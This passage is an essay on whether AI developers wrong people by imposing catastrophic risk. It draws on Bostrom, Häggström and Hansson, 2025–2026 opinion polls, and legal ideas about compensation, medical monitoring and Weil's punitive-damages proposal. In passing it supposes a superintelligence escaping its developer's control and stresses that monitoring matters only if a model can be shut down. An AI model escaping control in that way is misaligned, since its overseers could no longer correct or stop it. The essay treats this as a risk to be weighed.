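The best launch date differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 99.93% chance of surviving the coming year, so she should prefer to wait a year if that would lower her risk of dying from the launch from 10% to 9.9%. A man with cancer who has a 30% chance of dying within the year should prefer an immediate launch even if waiting would remove the launch risk entirely, because launching now gives him a 90% chance of survival and waiting gives him 70%.

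Bostrom accepts that these interests conflict. Other things being equal, he thinks people who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and can't wait as long. The launch should come sooner still under moral theories that give extra weight to the interests of the worst off. He considers the opposite view, that a person who dies after seventy or so has already had a full life, but suspects it appeals mainly because old age is so often painful and lonely now.

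A developer can argue powerfully for the man with cancer, since a delay that protects healthy young people may remove his only chance. Advocates of a slower pace should admit that people like him could die because of it. But the developer's duty to help him is usually weaker than its duty not to endanger the 20-year-old. If he needed an organ transplant, his doctors couldn't expose her to a 10% risk of death to get him one, even if he had very little time left.

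Averages hide this kind of conflict. Bostrom notes that x can also be read as the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A LessWrong reader pointed out that if that share were certain to die, the simplest model would favour killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that it would be misleading to call such a risk "acceptable". He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same, and that the lottery would produce very unequal outcomes. His answer is sensible, but it means that a rise in life expectancy can't by itself show that a launch wrongs nobody.

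The models also assume that everyone who survives the launch gets the benefits. Bostrom sets aside who would gain most, though he mentions that citizens of the leading country may benefit more, and that people who take part in a successful launch may gain disproportionate profits and glory.

Suppose a farmer in Malawi has 40 years left and faces a 10% risk of death from a launch. If the launch succeeds, she may get the new treatments, and if she doesn't get them, her life goes on as before. If the treatments would give her 1,400 years and she doesn't discount the future, the launch raises her life expectancy if her chance of getting them exceeds about 0.3%. If she discounts the future at 3% a year, she needs a 14% chance. If the treatments would add only 20 years and she doesn't discount, she needs 22%. The promised treatments may therefore justify the risk to her, but only on generous assumptions,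 and she cannot hold the developers to their promise.

Hansson's test requires the arrangement to work to the farmer's own advantage, so if she loses from the gamble, other people's gains don't answer her complaint. A developer that wants to rely on these benefits could strengthen its case by binding itself now to share them, because a general hope that prices will fall gives her very little.

### Rescue and improvement

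Even when the same person bears the risk and gets the benefit, the kind of benefit may matter. A lifeguard may break an unconscious swimmer's rib while dragging her out of the water, but he may not break it in an operation to make her a faster swimmer while she is asleep, even if she would value the speed more than she minded the injury. Many people think that preventing a serious harm can justify injuring someone without her agreement, while merely making her life better can't. Bostrom's formula doesn't distinguish between these benefits, because q₁ counts improvements on the same scale as years of life.

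Superintelligence might both rescue people, for example by curing a child's leukaemia, and improve the lives of healthy people, for example by making them ten times as enjoyable. Centuries of extra life are harder to classify. If ageing is a fatal illness, as in the surgery analogy, all 1,400 years count as a rescue. But if a woman dies in her sleep at 95, it is doubtful that somebody ought to have rescued her by endangering everyone else. If only deaths that cut a normal life short call for rescue, the benefit that could justify imposing a risk without consent is closer to the 20 extra years, for which the limit is 33%.

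A 10% risk is well below that limit, so the distinction doesn't defeat the developers' argument when the alternative is never launching. But it does strengthen the case for delay. With only 20 extra years to gain, a one-year wait is worthwhile even at the model's high death rate if it lowers a 10% risk to 9.4%, counting the value of the year itself. A rescuer also has to choose the safest method available. If the lifeguard could have reached the swimmer in time with a boat and brought her in unhurt, he can't defend breaking her rib by saying that she would otherwise have drowned.

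## Public opinion and the question of consent

A developer wouldn't need to show that the gamble is good for everyone if everyone had agreed to take it. A mountain guide who is honest about the dangers doesn't wrong his clients by leading them up, even if the climb is a bad idea. Consent would therefore be the simplest answer to step 4 of the charge, which denies that developers have an adequate justification.

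### One veto or none

In medicine, a patient gives informed consent when she understands what the doctor proposes and is free to refuse it. Häggström borrows Hansson's dilemma about extending this idea to large projects. If everyone a project affects must consent, any one person can stop it. If some people's consent isn't required, they bear the risk without agreeing to it, and Hansson would not call that informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

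If everyone in the world could veto frontier AI development, it would in effect be banned even if nearly everyone supported it. Suppose each person had an independent one in a million chance of refusing. About 8,000 of the world's eight billion people would then refuse, and the chance that nobody would is about e⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Häggström thinks that vetoes of this kind would halt the technological progress that has created so much wealth.

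One could limit the veto to projects that might kill everyone. Such a veto would not have stopped railways or vaccines, so it would block much less progress than a general one. But it would also let one person deny a cure to millions of patients, who would have no veto over the delay. A supporter can reply that nobody needs permission to refrain from endangering others. That is true, but it is still hard to believe that one person's refusal should outweigh the agreement of billions.

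Collective consent is a more promising solution. A population authorises a project through a fair procedure, and the decision also binds those who voted against it. Häggström points to work by the philosopher Varelius on its prospects. When a town votes to build a dam, the residents who voted no also have to live below it, but they had a say and can campaign to reverse the decision.

A majority's authority seems to depend on whether the group has to take some risk. If two of the three passengers in Häggström's taxi want to jump the gap, the third still has a complaint, because the driver could wait for the bridge to close. If the same three people were in a leaking lifeboat with two dangerous routes to the shore, they couldn't split up or stay where they were, so a vote seems fair even to the person who loses it. Frontier AI resembles the lifeboat in that everyone shares one outcome, but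 waiting is possible, as it is in the taxi, although people would go on dying of disease in the meantime.

Häggström considers geoengineering perhaps the closest analogy to AI in the literature on consent, and cites a discussion of it by the philosopher Wong. A single country might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which could change the rainfall on other continents. Its government could argue that global warming already harms people who never agreed to it, so doing nothing also imposes harm on them. AI developers can't make quite the same argument about cancer and old age, because nobody is imposing those. A government could also stop spraying if the rains failed, though the warming would return, whereas a company might have no way to regain control of a superintelligence that had escaped.

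Häggström gives up the medical model for projects on this scale but still asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent". No government or company has held a vote that could provide it, so the best evidence of what people want comes from polls.

### What the polls found

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% either opposed building superhuman AI at all or wanted developers to wait for proof that it would be safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

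A year later, Politico hired the polling firm Public First to survey more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries. The Ukrainian news site Irtafax reports that, depending on the country, 45% to 51% supported a pause in developing more powerful AI and 31% to 40% wanted to continue. Support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany, according to Digi24's Romanian report *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

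Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Another 14% chose the present pace and 5% a faster one, according to the Arabic-language site Elbalad. Other American polls asked only whether AI is moving too fast. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% thought so, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In an Economist/YouGov poll, 71% did, as reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

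| Pollster or sponsor | Who answered, and when | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | When, if ever, to develop superhuman AI | 64% not until proven safe, or never; 5% as quickly as possible |
| Economist/YouGov, as reported by Tech Newsday | Americans, May 2026 | Whether AI is moving too fast | 71% too fast |
| Public First for Politico, as reported by Irtafax | Over 2,000 people in each of six countries, 13–15 September 2026 | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 45–51% pause; 31–40% continue |
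| AP-NORC, as reported by the Los Angeles Times | US adults, September 2026 | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27% and 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 September 2026 | Stop, slow down, same pace or faster | 30%, 47%, 14% and 5% |

Evidence from outside the West is scarce. The six countries in Politico's poll contain only about 8% of the world's population. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) describes a spring 2024 survey of 11 countries, including South Korea. About 60% of South Koreans wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, compared with more than 80% in Britain. That question wasn't about superintelligence, and people who want a regulator may still accept continued AI development.

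### How the questions shape the answers

The share of Americans who seem to want development to stop depends heavily on the alternatives a poll offers. It was 30% in Quinnipiac's poll, where people could also choose to slow down. It was 48% in Politico's poll, where the only other choice was to carry on, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). When the Future of Life Institute asked about an "immediate pause" until advanced AI is proven safe, 64% were in favour. People with much the same opinions could have produced all three results.

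Pollsters also build reasons into the answer options. Politico's pause option included the claim that AI is good enough already, while the option to continue promised "significant benefits". Someone who is disappointed with today's AI but fears more advanced systems had no obvious answer to choose. People can also favor both caution and competition with China until a poll makes them choose. In *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025), 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Yet 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to keep competing with China. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China does, though they also wanted development to slow down.

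A sponsor can also influence how people interpret the results. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", as Hardin (2026) quotes him in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. He counted everyone who hadn't chosen the fastest option, whatever else they thought. But sponsorship doesn't seem to explain the institute's main findings, since pollsters who aren't campaigning on the issue also find that few people want AI to go faster.

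Politico and CBS News ran their polls within about ten days of Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, when warnings of extinction were all over the news. But the institute's poll and the Economist's had already found majorities for caution well before the resignation, so timing alone doesn't explain the support.

The polls are less informative about how much risk people would accept. In Politico's poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI destroys humanity, but only 48% chose the pause. So at least 15% saw such a risk and didn't choose the pause. Some of them may think the benefits are worth the risk, and others may have been unsure what to do. "Moderate" could mean 1% to one person and 30% to another, so nobody can turn these answers into a limit like HSE's.

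### Refusal and approval

A population that mostly opposes a project has not collectively consented to it, so a sound poll that finds majority opposition is good evidence against consent. A poll that finds majority approval is much weaker evidence of consent. If most of your neighbours told a pollster they would accept a road through their gardens, the council still wouldn't have permission to build it. They answered in a few seconds, without seeing the plans, and had no reason to think their answers would settle anything.

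Majorities have clearly rejected the present pace. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, and 19% wanted them to keep their current pace or speed up. But support for a pause reached only 51% even in Britain. The polls are therefore strong evidence that Americans haven't agreed to the current race, but weak evidence that they would refuse a slower and more closely supervised programme.

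Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, believes that people have come to fear AI before having much experience with it. Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026), a Hungarian report on Politico's poll, notes that a third of respondents had never or hardly ever used AI. Chilson may be right, and his point is a good reason not to treat a poll as a measure of the danger. But a refusal needn't be well informed to count. If a woman won't lend you her car because of her horoscope, you still may not take the car.

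### Whether people have already agreed

People may have consented to frontier AI development through their actions. A woman who boards a bus accepts the ordinary risks of the road without signing anything. Huge numbers of people use chatbots, many of them pay, and the heads of AI companies have publicly warned about extinction since 2023. A subscriber who knows about the warnings is helping to fund the work, which may weaken any complaint she has about it.

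Many people, however, don't use chatbots. In March 2026, 27% of Americans volunteered that they had never used AI tools (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). People who do use a product also don't necessarily approve of what the company does next. A woman who rides a company's bus hasn't agreed to let it test buses without brakes on her street.

Many people use AI without feeling comfortable about it. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites an Ipsos poll in which 63% of American adults said AI products made them nervous and 63% expected to use AI tools more, so at least 26% gave both answers. Using AI counts as consent to the risk of extinction only if people can refuse that risk by not using it. They can't, because someone who stops using chatbots faces the same risk as before.

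Elected governments are a better source of consent, because they routinely decide which risks people must put up with. The owner of a chemical plant, for example, needs a permit but not the consent of each resident, and residents who object can vote against the officials who granted it. American leaders have heard the warnings about AI, and Trump has openly opposed a slowdown. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, which Trump rejected, saying that America should lead the AI race (as The Blaze reports). The developers can fairly say that the elected president wants them to continue.

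AP-NORC found that 67% of Americans disapprove of how Trump is handling AI, but this gives critics little support, because governments may do unpopular things, such as raise taxes. When a government raises taxes or conscripts soldiers, however, it normally passes a law first, and courts and opposition parties can challenge it. No American law authorises a company to impose any chance of death on the population, let alone 10%, and a president's wish to win the AI race falls well short of a permit with conditions.

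In 2025 Häggström wanted elections centred on AI risk, with well-informed voters, but saw none. The American midterm elections of November 2026 came closer. A few days before them, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a study by the firm Bryson Gillette in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But data centres were also prominent in major races, according to the Los Angeles Times, and a vote for or against a data centre in one's county is weak evidence of a view on human extinction.

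The last claim is that people would agree if they understood the benefits. If your kitchen catches fire while you are on holiday, your neighbour may break down the door, because you would obviously want him to. In the same way, a developer can argue that people who fear AI are mistaken about their interests, and that nearly everyone would choose a longer, healthier life once they saw that it was really on offer. Many people distrusted earlier inventions that their grandchildren came to depend on.

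Unlike the neighbour, who can't ask you in time, a developer that believes people would agree once they had the facts can publish those facts and ask. The developer also has an interest in believing they would say yes. The Future of Life Institute reports that respondents who knew more about AI tended to see both its benefits and its dangers, and wanted tighter safeguards. This finding comes from a campaigning sponsor and doesn't show what people would decide after long study, but it doesn't support the idea that opposition is mostly ignorance. Häggström's charge of paternalism applies here too, although paternalism is meant to benefit people and this development might kill them.

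### Foreigners and children

Even if Congress passed a law approving the work, it could consent only on behalf of Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. A farmer in Malawi can't vote for Congress, and her own government can't license or forbid anything OpenAI does in California. A Chinese citizen's government has its own companies to restrain, but she can't vote it out. Even on the most generous theory of consent through government, neither woman has authorised anyone in San Francisco to endanger her.

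Some 2 billion people, about a quarter of the world's population, are under 15. Parents ordinarily consent for their children, but only to things that serve the child. A mother may agree to a vaccine that carries a small risk because it protects her son, but she may not enter him in a dangerous medical trial to help his grandfather. If waiting a few years would make superintelligence much safer, waiting is in a healthy child's interest, and the child's parents have no authority to consent to rushing it. The parents of a child with a fatal illness might reasonably want it sooner.

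An election among adults would tend to underweight children's interests. Older people have more reason to want an early launch, so if people voted purely in their own interest, a vote restricted to adults would favour haste more than one that included children. Most grandparents don't vote that way, but a fair procedure would still need somebody whose job was to speak for the children.

### What would count as authorisation

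The best-known demand for public authorisation is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*). The statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

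Russell, who signed the statement, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But the statement uses the word "prohibition", and adequate safety measures alone wouldn't be enough to lift it. Experts would have to agree that a system was safe, and the public would have to want it. Requiring both makes sense, because people can hardly give informed consent while experts disagree about what they would be consenting to.

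The signatories don't define "strong public buy-in" or say which public they mean. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the institute, says that no developer has been asking humanity whether this is OK, and adds, "We did – and they think it's unacceptable." But the institute had asked 2,000 Americans. By that standard, a company could claim humanity's permission by finding 2,000 Americans who approved. "Buy-in" is also weaker than consent, since people can come to accept something after it is too late to stop it.

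For a decision to count as authorisation, people would have to know what they were deciding on, such as a particular kind of system with published test results that outsiders had checked. They would also need the power to say no, which a consultation that companies can ignore doesn't give them. Companies would therefore have to commit beforehand to stopping if the answer was no. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* describes an early plan for OpenAI to let people "elect representatives to a new governance board". A board with power over training and releases could have given outsiders some control, depending on who was allowed to vote.

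The public might not want companies to organise the vote. In the full results of a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), technology companies came fourth among the bodies that Americans thought should determine the development of advanced AI, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. An expert body could judge whether a system is safe, but it would have no special authority to decide how much danger other people should accept.

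A worldwide referendum is probably out of reach. One alternative is an assembly of people chosen by lot. An assembly of 1,000 in proportion to the world's population would include about 180 Indians, 42 Americans and perhaps three Malawians. Members could spend months questioning developers and critics, which poll respondents can't do. Another alternative is a treaty that national parliaments ratify after a public debate. India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together contain about half of humanity, so their agreement would be significant evidence of consent, though weaker evidence where citizens can't campaign against the treaty.

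Either procedure would leave some people at risk against their will. A majority probably has no right to expose a minority to a 10% chance of death for the sake of longer lives, just as two passengers can't authorise the taxi driver to jump the bridge with the third still in the car. If the risk were one in a million, the objection would be much weaker, and a fair vote might well be enough. The outvoted would at least have had a chance to argue and refuse, which nobody has offered the farmer in Malawi.

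## Repair and compensation in present law and practice

If the expected benefits don't justify the risk and nobody has authorised it, frontier developers are wronging the people they expose and owe them repair. Money is the most familiar kind of repair, but it rarely comes first, because someone who is still wronging others should stop before offering to pay them.

### What developers would owe besides money

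If frontier development wrongs people, ending the wrong means stopping the work that creates the risk, or slowing down until the developer can justify the risk that remains. The pauses of 2026 were too short to do this, though they showed that companies can stop. Anthropic would object that its departure would leave the field to more careless rivals. If that is true, the people at risk have no reason to want it to leave, and it owes them whichever course lowers their risk the most. But a company that earns tens of billions of dollars a year by staying shouldn't be the only judge of whether staying helps, so it would also owe them evidence that outsiders can check.

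The second duty is disclosure. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, discuss another of McCarthy's cases. Jones is visiting a hospital when scientists accidentally expose her to radiation, which slightly raises her chance of an incurable, lethal cancer. The scientists should surely tell her, whatever they pay her, because she may want to change her plans. Governments, journalists and independent researchers can use a developer's test results, even if a farmer in Malawi can't do much with them. The developer should publish reports of its incidents and its own estimates of the danger, and say what would make it stop development. It could show details that would help attackers only to inspectors.

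To acknowledge a wrong, a company has to do more than warn of a danger. Someone who did nothing to cause a danger can still warn about it, as a meteorologist does when forecasting a flood and as the 2023 statement did about extinction. A man who has weakened a dam should also say that he did it and that he owed it to the people downstream not to. An apology from a developer that carried on exactly as before would be worth little.

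Stopping also wouldn't remove the danger that rivals pose. The company could share its safety research with them, or pay for defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Much of this is prevention that the company already owed people. A driver who fixes his brakes after running a red light hasn't compensated the pedestrians he endangered. These measures look more like repair when they go beyond what the company already had to do, and when they protect people from dangers it can no longer control.

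### Before the catastrophe or not at all

Courts normally make people pay for an injury after it has happened. After an extinction there would be no court, no company, and no victims or heirs to receive the money. Any compensation for extinction would therefore have to be paid beforehand.

This rules out the usual way of compensating people for risks. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) holds that people have a right against any risk being imposed on them and that, other things being equal, anyone who infringes a right owes compensation. It seems to follow that every driver owes money to every pedestrian he passes. McCarthy avoids this conclusion by describing two ways to compensate someone. Under the Direct Payment Rule, a person who imposes a one in ten risk of a $100 loss pays $10 immediately. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, he pays the full $100 if the loss occurs and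 nothing if it doesn't. Someone guaranteed full compensation ends up no worse off whether or not the loss occurs, so McCarthy counts the guarantee itself as compensation. On this view, a driver has already compensated the pedestrians he doesn't hit, provided he would certainly have paid if he had hit them.

The Natural Lottery Rule is also far cheaper to administer. For a one in ten thousand risk, the Direct Payment Rule requires about ten thousand times as many payments. It also requires someone to work out the probability of harm. Avoiding that step would be a great advantage for AI, because nobody knows the probability. But the Natural Lottery Rule relies on a guarantee of compensation, which is worthless to people if the harm is their own extinction. The developer therefore has to use the Direct Payment Rule, which requires the unknown probability.

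The case of Jones has the same structure. No sum would make up for her death if she developed the cancer, but Handfield and Pisciotta suggest that the scientists could pay her now. The right amount is whatever would have persuaded her to accept the radiation beforehand. If she stayed healthy, she would keep the money, and if she developed the cancer, she would still have some years to spend it. A payment for the risk from AI would likewise have to come early enough for people to enjoy it.

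*Corrective Justice and Liability for Increasing Risks* (Schroeder 1990) advocated another option, a common pool. In Handfield and Pisciotta's version, everyone who imposes risks is liable for the harm they can expect to cause, and the money goes to whoever actually gets hurt. If ten drivers each impose a 5% risk of a $200 injury on each of the other nine, each driver is liable for nine payments of $10. A pool like this can't help with extinction, but it could help the survivors of a smaller AI disaster, even if nobody could tell which company's model had caused it.

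### Whether exposure alone earns compensation

Many lawyers think that people who have only been put at risk should get no compensation. Goldberg and Zipursky (2002), in *Unrealized Torts*, argue that negligence law imposes a duty to take care not to injure people, not a duty to avoid creating risks of injury, so nobody breaches it until somebody gets hurt. They also reject treating heightened risk as a harm in itself. Scheuerman (2024), in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, agrees that risk alone doesn't set back anyone's interests and concludes that private lawsuits shouldn't compensate people for it.

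Handfield and Pisciotta concede that injury-based theories probably fit existing negligence law better than McCarthy's theory, which they defend as a moral standard for judging that law. The two sides therefore disagree less than it first appears. A civil court might award the sleeper in the roulette case nothing, but the shooter would still have a moral debt to him.

American courts have made a partial exception for medical monitoring, in which a polluter pays for tests that could catch disease early in people it has exposed to a toxic substance. *Medical Monitoring Recovery for PFAS Exposure* reports that at least 16 states recognise such claims, generally without requiring a present injury. Results vary widely between states. In Vermont, the plastics company Saint-Gobain settled for $34 million over contaminated soil and groundwater, including $6 million to monitor residents' health, according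 to Insurance Journal's *New Vermont Law Permits Lawsuits Seeking Medical Monitoring for Toxic Exposure* (2022). In New Hampshire, the state's Supreme Court ruled in the company's favour that people without a present injury can't claim the cost of monitoring, even if their risk of disease has risen, according to NHPR's *NH Supreme Court rules against medical monitoring for people exposed to toxins* (2023).

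Most recent rulings have agreed with New Hampshire's. The Washington Legal Foundation (2023), an advocacy group, counts about two rejections for every acceptance by state high courts since a 1997 US Supreme Court decision. In October 2025, a Colorado appeals court held that a higher risk of future illness doesn't by itself give anyone standing to sue, according to the law firm Dechert (2025).

Goldberg and Zipursky accept some monitoring awards but don't regard them as damages. In their view, the court is ordering the polluter to fund medical care before an injury develops, which explains why judges are reluctant to award lump sums. This account suits AI rather well, since a court or legislature could make developers pay for independent monitoring of their models, much as a polluter pays for blood tests.

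But the precedent has limits. The Vermont General Assembly's *Medical monitoring for exposure to proven toxic substances* covers people whose exposure is significantly greater than that of the general population. With AI, the general population is the exposed group, so nobody would qualify. The danger from AI is also unproven, unlike that of a known poison. And a blood test helps Jones only because doctors may be able to treat what they find. Similarly, monitoring a model is useful only if somebody can shut it down.

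### The size of the bill

Suppose, for illustration, that a life is worth $1 million and that the right payment for a risk of death is its probability times that amount. Each person would then be owed $100,000 for a 10% risk of death, and eight billion people would be owed $800 trillion in total.

Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. In August, a source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. These figures total about $135 billion a year, compared with world output of about $120 trillion.

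| Risk of death for each person | Payment to each | Total | Time to produce it from world output | Time to pay it from the two companies' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | $800 trillion | 6.7 years | 5,900 years |
| 1 in 500 | $2,000 | $16 trillion | 7 weeks | 119 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $8 trillion | 3.5 weeks | 59 years |
| 1 in 1 million | $1 | $8 billion | 35 minutes | 3 weeks |

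In the earlier example, ten companies together created a 10% risk, of which one company added 1 in 500. If that company were held responsible for an equal tenth of the total instead, it would owe five times as much. A company that gave away all of a $70 billion revenue, keeping nothing for salaries or chips, could pay for a risk of about 1 in 114,000.

These totals are probably too low. American regulators value a life at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, and using that figure would multiply every payment by at least ten. Someone who would accept $1 for a one in a million risk of death might refuse $100,000 for a one in ten risk, and hardly anyone would accept $1 million for certain death. Valuing lives according to local incomes would reduce the totals, but the farmer in Malawi would then get a tiny fraction of what a Californian gets for the same risk.

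Nobody could pay $800 trillion. The companies would have to raise it from the people they owed it to, because those people produce nearly everything that money can buy.

### Whether an unpayable debt makes the act wrong

The method gives sensible results for ordinary risks, so the size of this bill doesn't show that the method is broken, though a defender of the companies might say it does. Road crashes kill roughly 40,000 Americans a year. At $1 million each, that is $40 billion, or less than $200 per driver, well below what most drivers already pay for insurance. The bill for AI is absurdly large because a 10% chance of killing everyone is such a large risk. If the chance is one in a million, the same method gives a bill that OpenAI and Anthropic could pay.

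Being unable to pay doesn't prove that an act is wrong, either. A penniless man may take the drug that will save his life even though he can never replace it. The $800 trillion also leaves out the benefits. If frontier AI gives a sick woman a chance of a cure, and that chance is worth more than $100,000 to her, on Finkelstein's view of chances she is already better off on balance and the developer owes her nothing more. It would still owe the full $100,000 to a healthy man who gains nothing.

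So the size of the debt rules out only one defence, that developers may endanger people now because they will compensate them later. If the risk is anywhere near 10%, developers can't provide that compensation, so they have to argue that the risk is much smaller or that the benefits will reach the particular people who bear the risk.

Even a company that could pay compensation wouldn't necessarily be permitted to impose the risk. Suppose a stranger pushes $100,000 under your door, then points a ten-chamber revolver loaded with one round at you and pulls the trigger. If a life is valued at $1 million, he has paid in full for the one-in-ten risk, but you would still be right to call the police. McCarthy treats compensation and permissibility as separate questions, because an infringer owes compensation whether or not the infringement was permissible. He thinks that in normal circumstances no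 amount of good could justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without her consent.

A company can buy the right to endanger people only if they can refuse to sell it. If companies paid everyone automatically, the payment might become a fee for carrying on, and the richest company could afford to impose the most risk. Payment could do more to justify a tiny risk. If a company added one in a million to everyone's risk and paid each person well over $1, it would have a good case that it met Hansson's condition that the arrangement work to each person's advantage.

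### Punitive damages and insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that companies pay in advance for disasters they couldn't pay for afterwards. He reasons that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation wouldn't be feasible. Even a disaster with survivors could exceed what a company can pay. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that an AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Beyond that point, a worse disaster costs the company nothing extra, so it has no financial reason to prevent the additional harm.

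Weil calls the risks of AI catastrophe uninsurable and would use punitive damages to make companies pay for them before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system caused a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add damages for the risk of that catastrophe. The goal, according to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for companies to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

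Suppose a model has a one in a million chance of killing everyone and a one in ten chance of causing a smaller incident of the same kind. If each life is valued at $1 million, the expected loss from killing everyone is $8 billion. For the company to expect to pay that much, a court would have to award $80 billion after the smaller incident, which is more than OpenAI's reported yearly revenue. If the chance of killing everyone were 1 in 500, the award would have to be $160 trillion. The scheme therefore works best when the risk is already small or when smaller incidents are very common.

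Weil would make liability insurance compulsory to deal with companies that can't pay, with more cover required for models with more dangerous capabilities. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* summarises his framework, which also includes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. An insurer that might have to pay $80 billion would want to inspect the company's safeguards first. If no insurer would sell the cover, the company couldn't legally go ahead, so the requirement could become a ban. That may be the right result for a company that can't persuade anyone with money at stake that it is safe.

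The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like the kind of near miss Weil has in mind, but an American court would probably keep any punitive damages modest. The US Supreme Court has held that the Constitution seldom allows punitive damages to reach ten times the compensation for the actual loss. If the attack cost Hugging Face $5 million, punitive damages would be unlikely to exceed $45 million.

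A company could also respond by preventing embarrassing incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes that damages depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. A company would then pay most for incidents whose underlying fault could also cause a catastrophe. To apply such a formula, judges would need a good understanding of AI, which experts don't yet have.

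In a post for the legal research group LawAI, Weil names two further gaps in liability. It does little about a catastrophe that gives no warning, because no smaller case reaches a court first. Courts also can't sensibly hold a leading company liable for harm that its rivals cause while racing to catch up. Because of this second gap, liability would not cover much of what Anthropic's critics accuse it of.

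Weil presents his scheme as a way to make companies careful, and it may well do that, but it does less to repair the wrong to the people exposed. In an ordinary lawsuit the plaintiff collects the damages, so Hugging Face would receive money for a danger it shared with everyone else, and the farmer in Malawi would get nothing. Some American states already take a share of punitive damages for public use. A law could go further and put the part of each award that reflects catastrophic risk into a fund for everyone at risk.

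### Sharing the profits or reducing the risk

In 2020, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed another way to reach everyone. Under their windfall clause, a company would bind itself to give away a large part of its profits if these ever became extraordinarily high, for example above 1% of world output. That threshold is now about $1.2 trillion a year, nearly nine times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company made a profit of $2.4 trillion a year and gave away half of everything above the threshold, each person in the world would get $75 a year. With a life valued at $1 million, that would compensate each person for a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 13,000.

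A binding clause of this kind would partly answer the complaint that other people will collect the benefits, but it wouldn't compensate anyone for the risk they face now. If the company failed, killed everyone, or became very rich without passing the threshold, the people it had exposed to that risk would get nothing.

People might benefit more if companies spent compensation money on safety than if they paid it out. An $8 billion fund could give everybody in the world $1. If the same money lowered the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9%, it would be worth $1,000 to each person. Nobody knows whether $8 billion would buy that much safety, but even a hundredth of the effect would be worth ten times as much as the cash. The fund could pay for alignment research, for example, or for stockpiles of vaccines that would also be useful in an ordinary pandemic.

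An AI company shouldn't run its own compensation fund, because it could spend the money on its own alignment research. That research may help everyone, but it also makes the company's models easier to sell, and a company can't repay a debt by investing in its own products. An independent board with members from the countries at risk would be a better choice, though some people would still prefer to be paid directly.

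### What the law requires now

The main AI laws focus on prevention and disclosure. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, but these go to public funds. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and allow compensation only for people who have suffered actual damage.

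California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk in September 2024 but signed a milder one a year later. Since January 2026, that law has required large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI earns in eight minutes. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws give the public some disclosure, but neither compensates people for being exposed to a catastrophic risk or lets them sue the developer for it.

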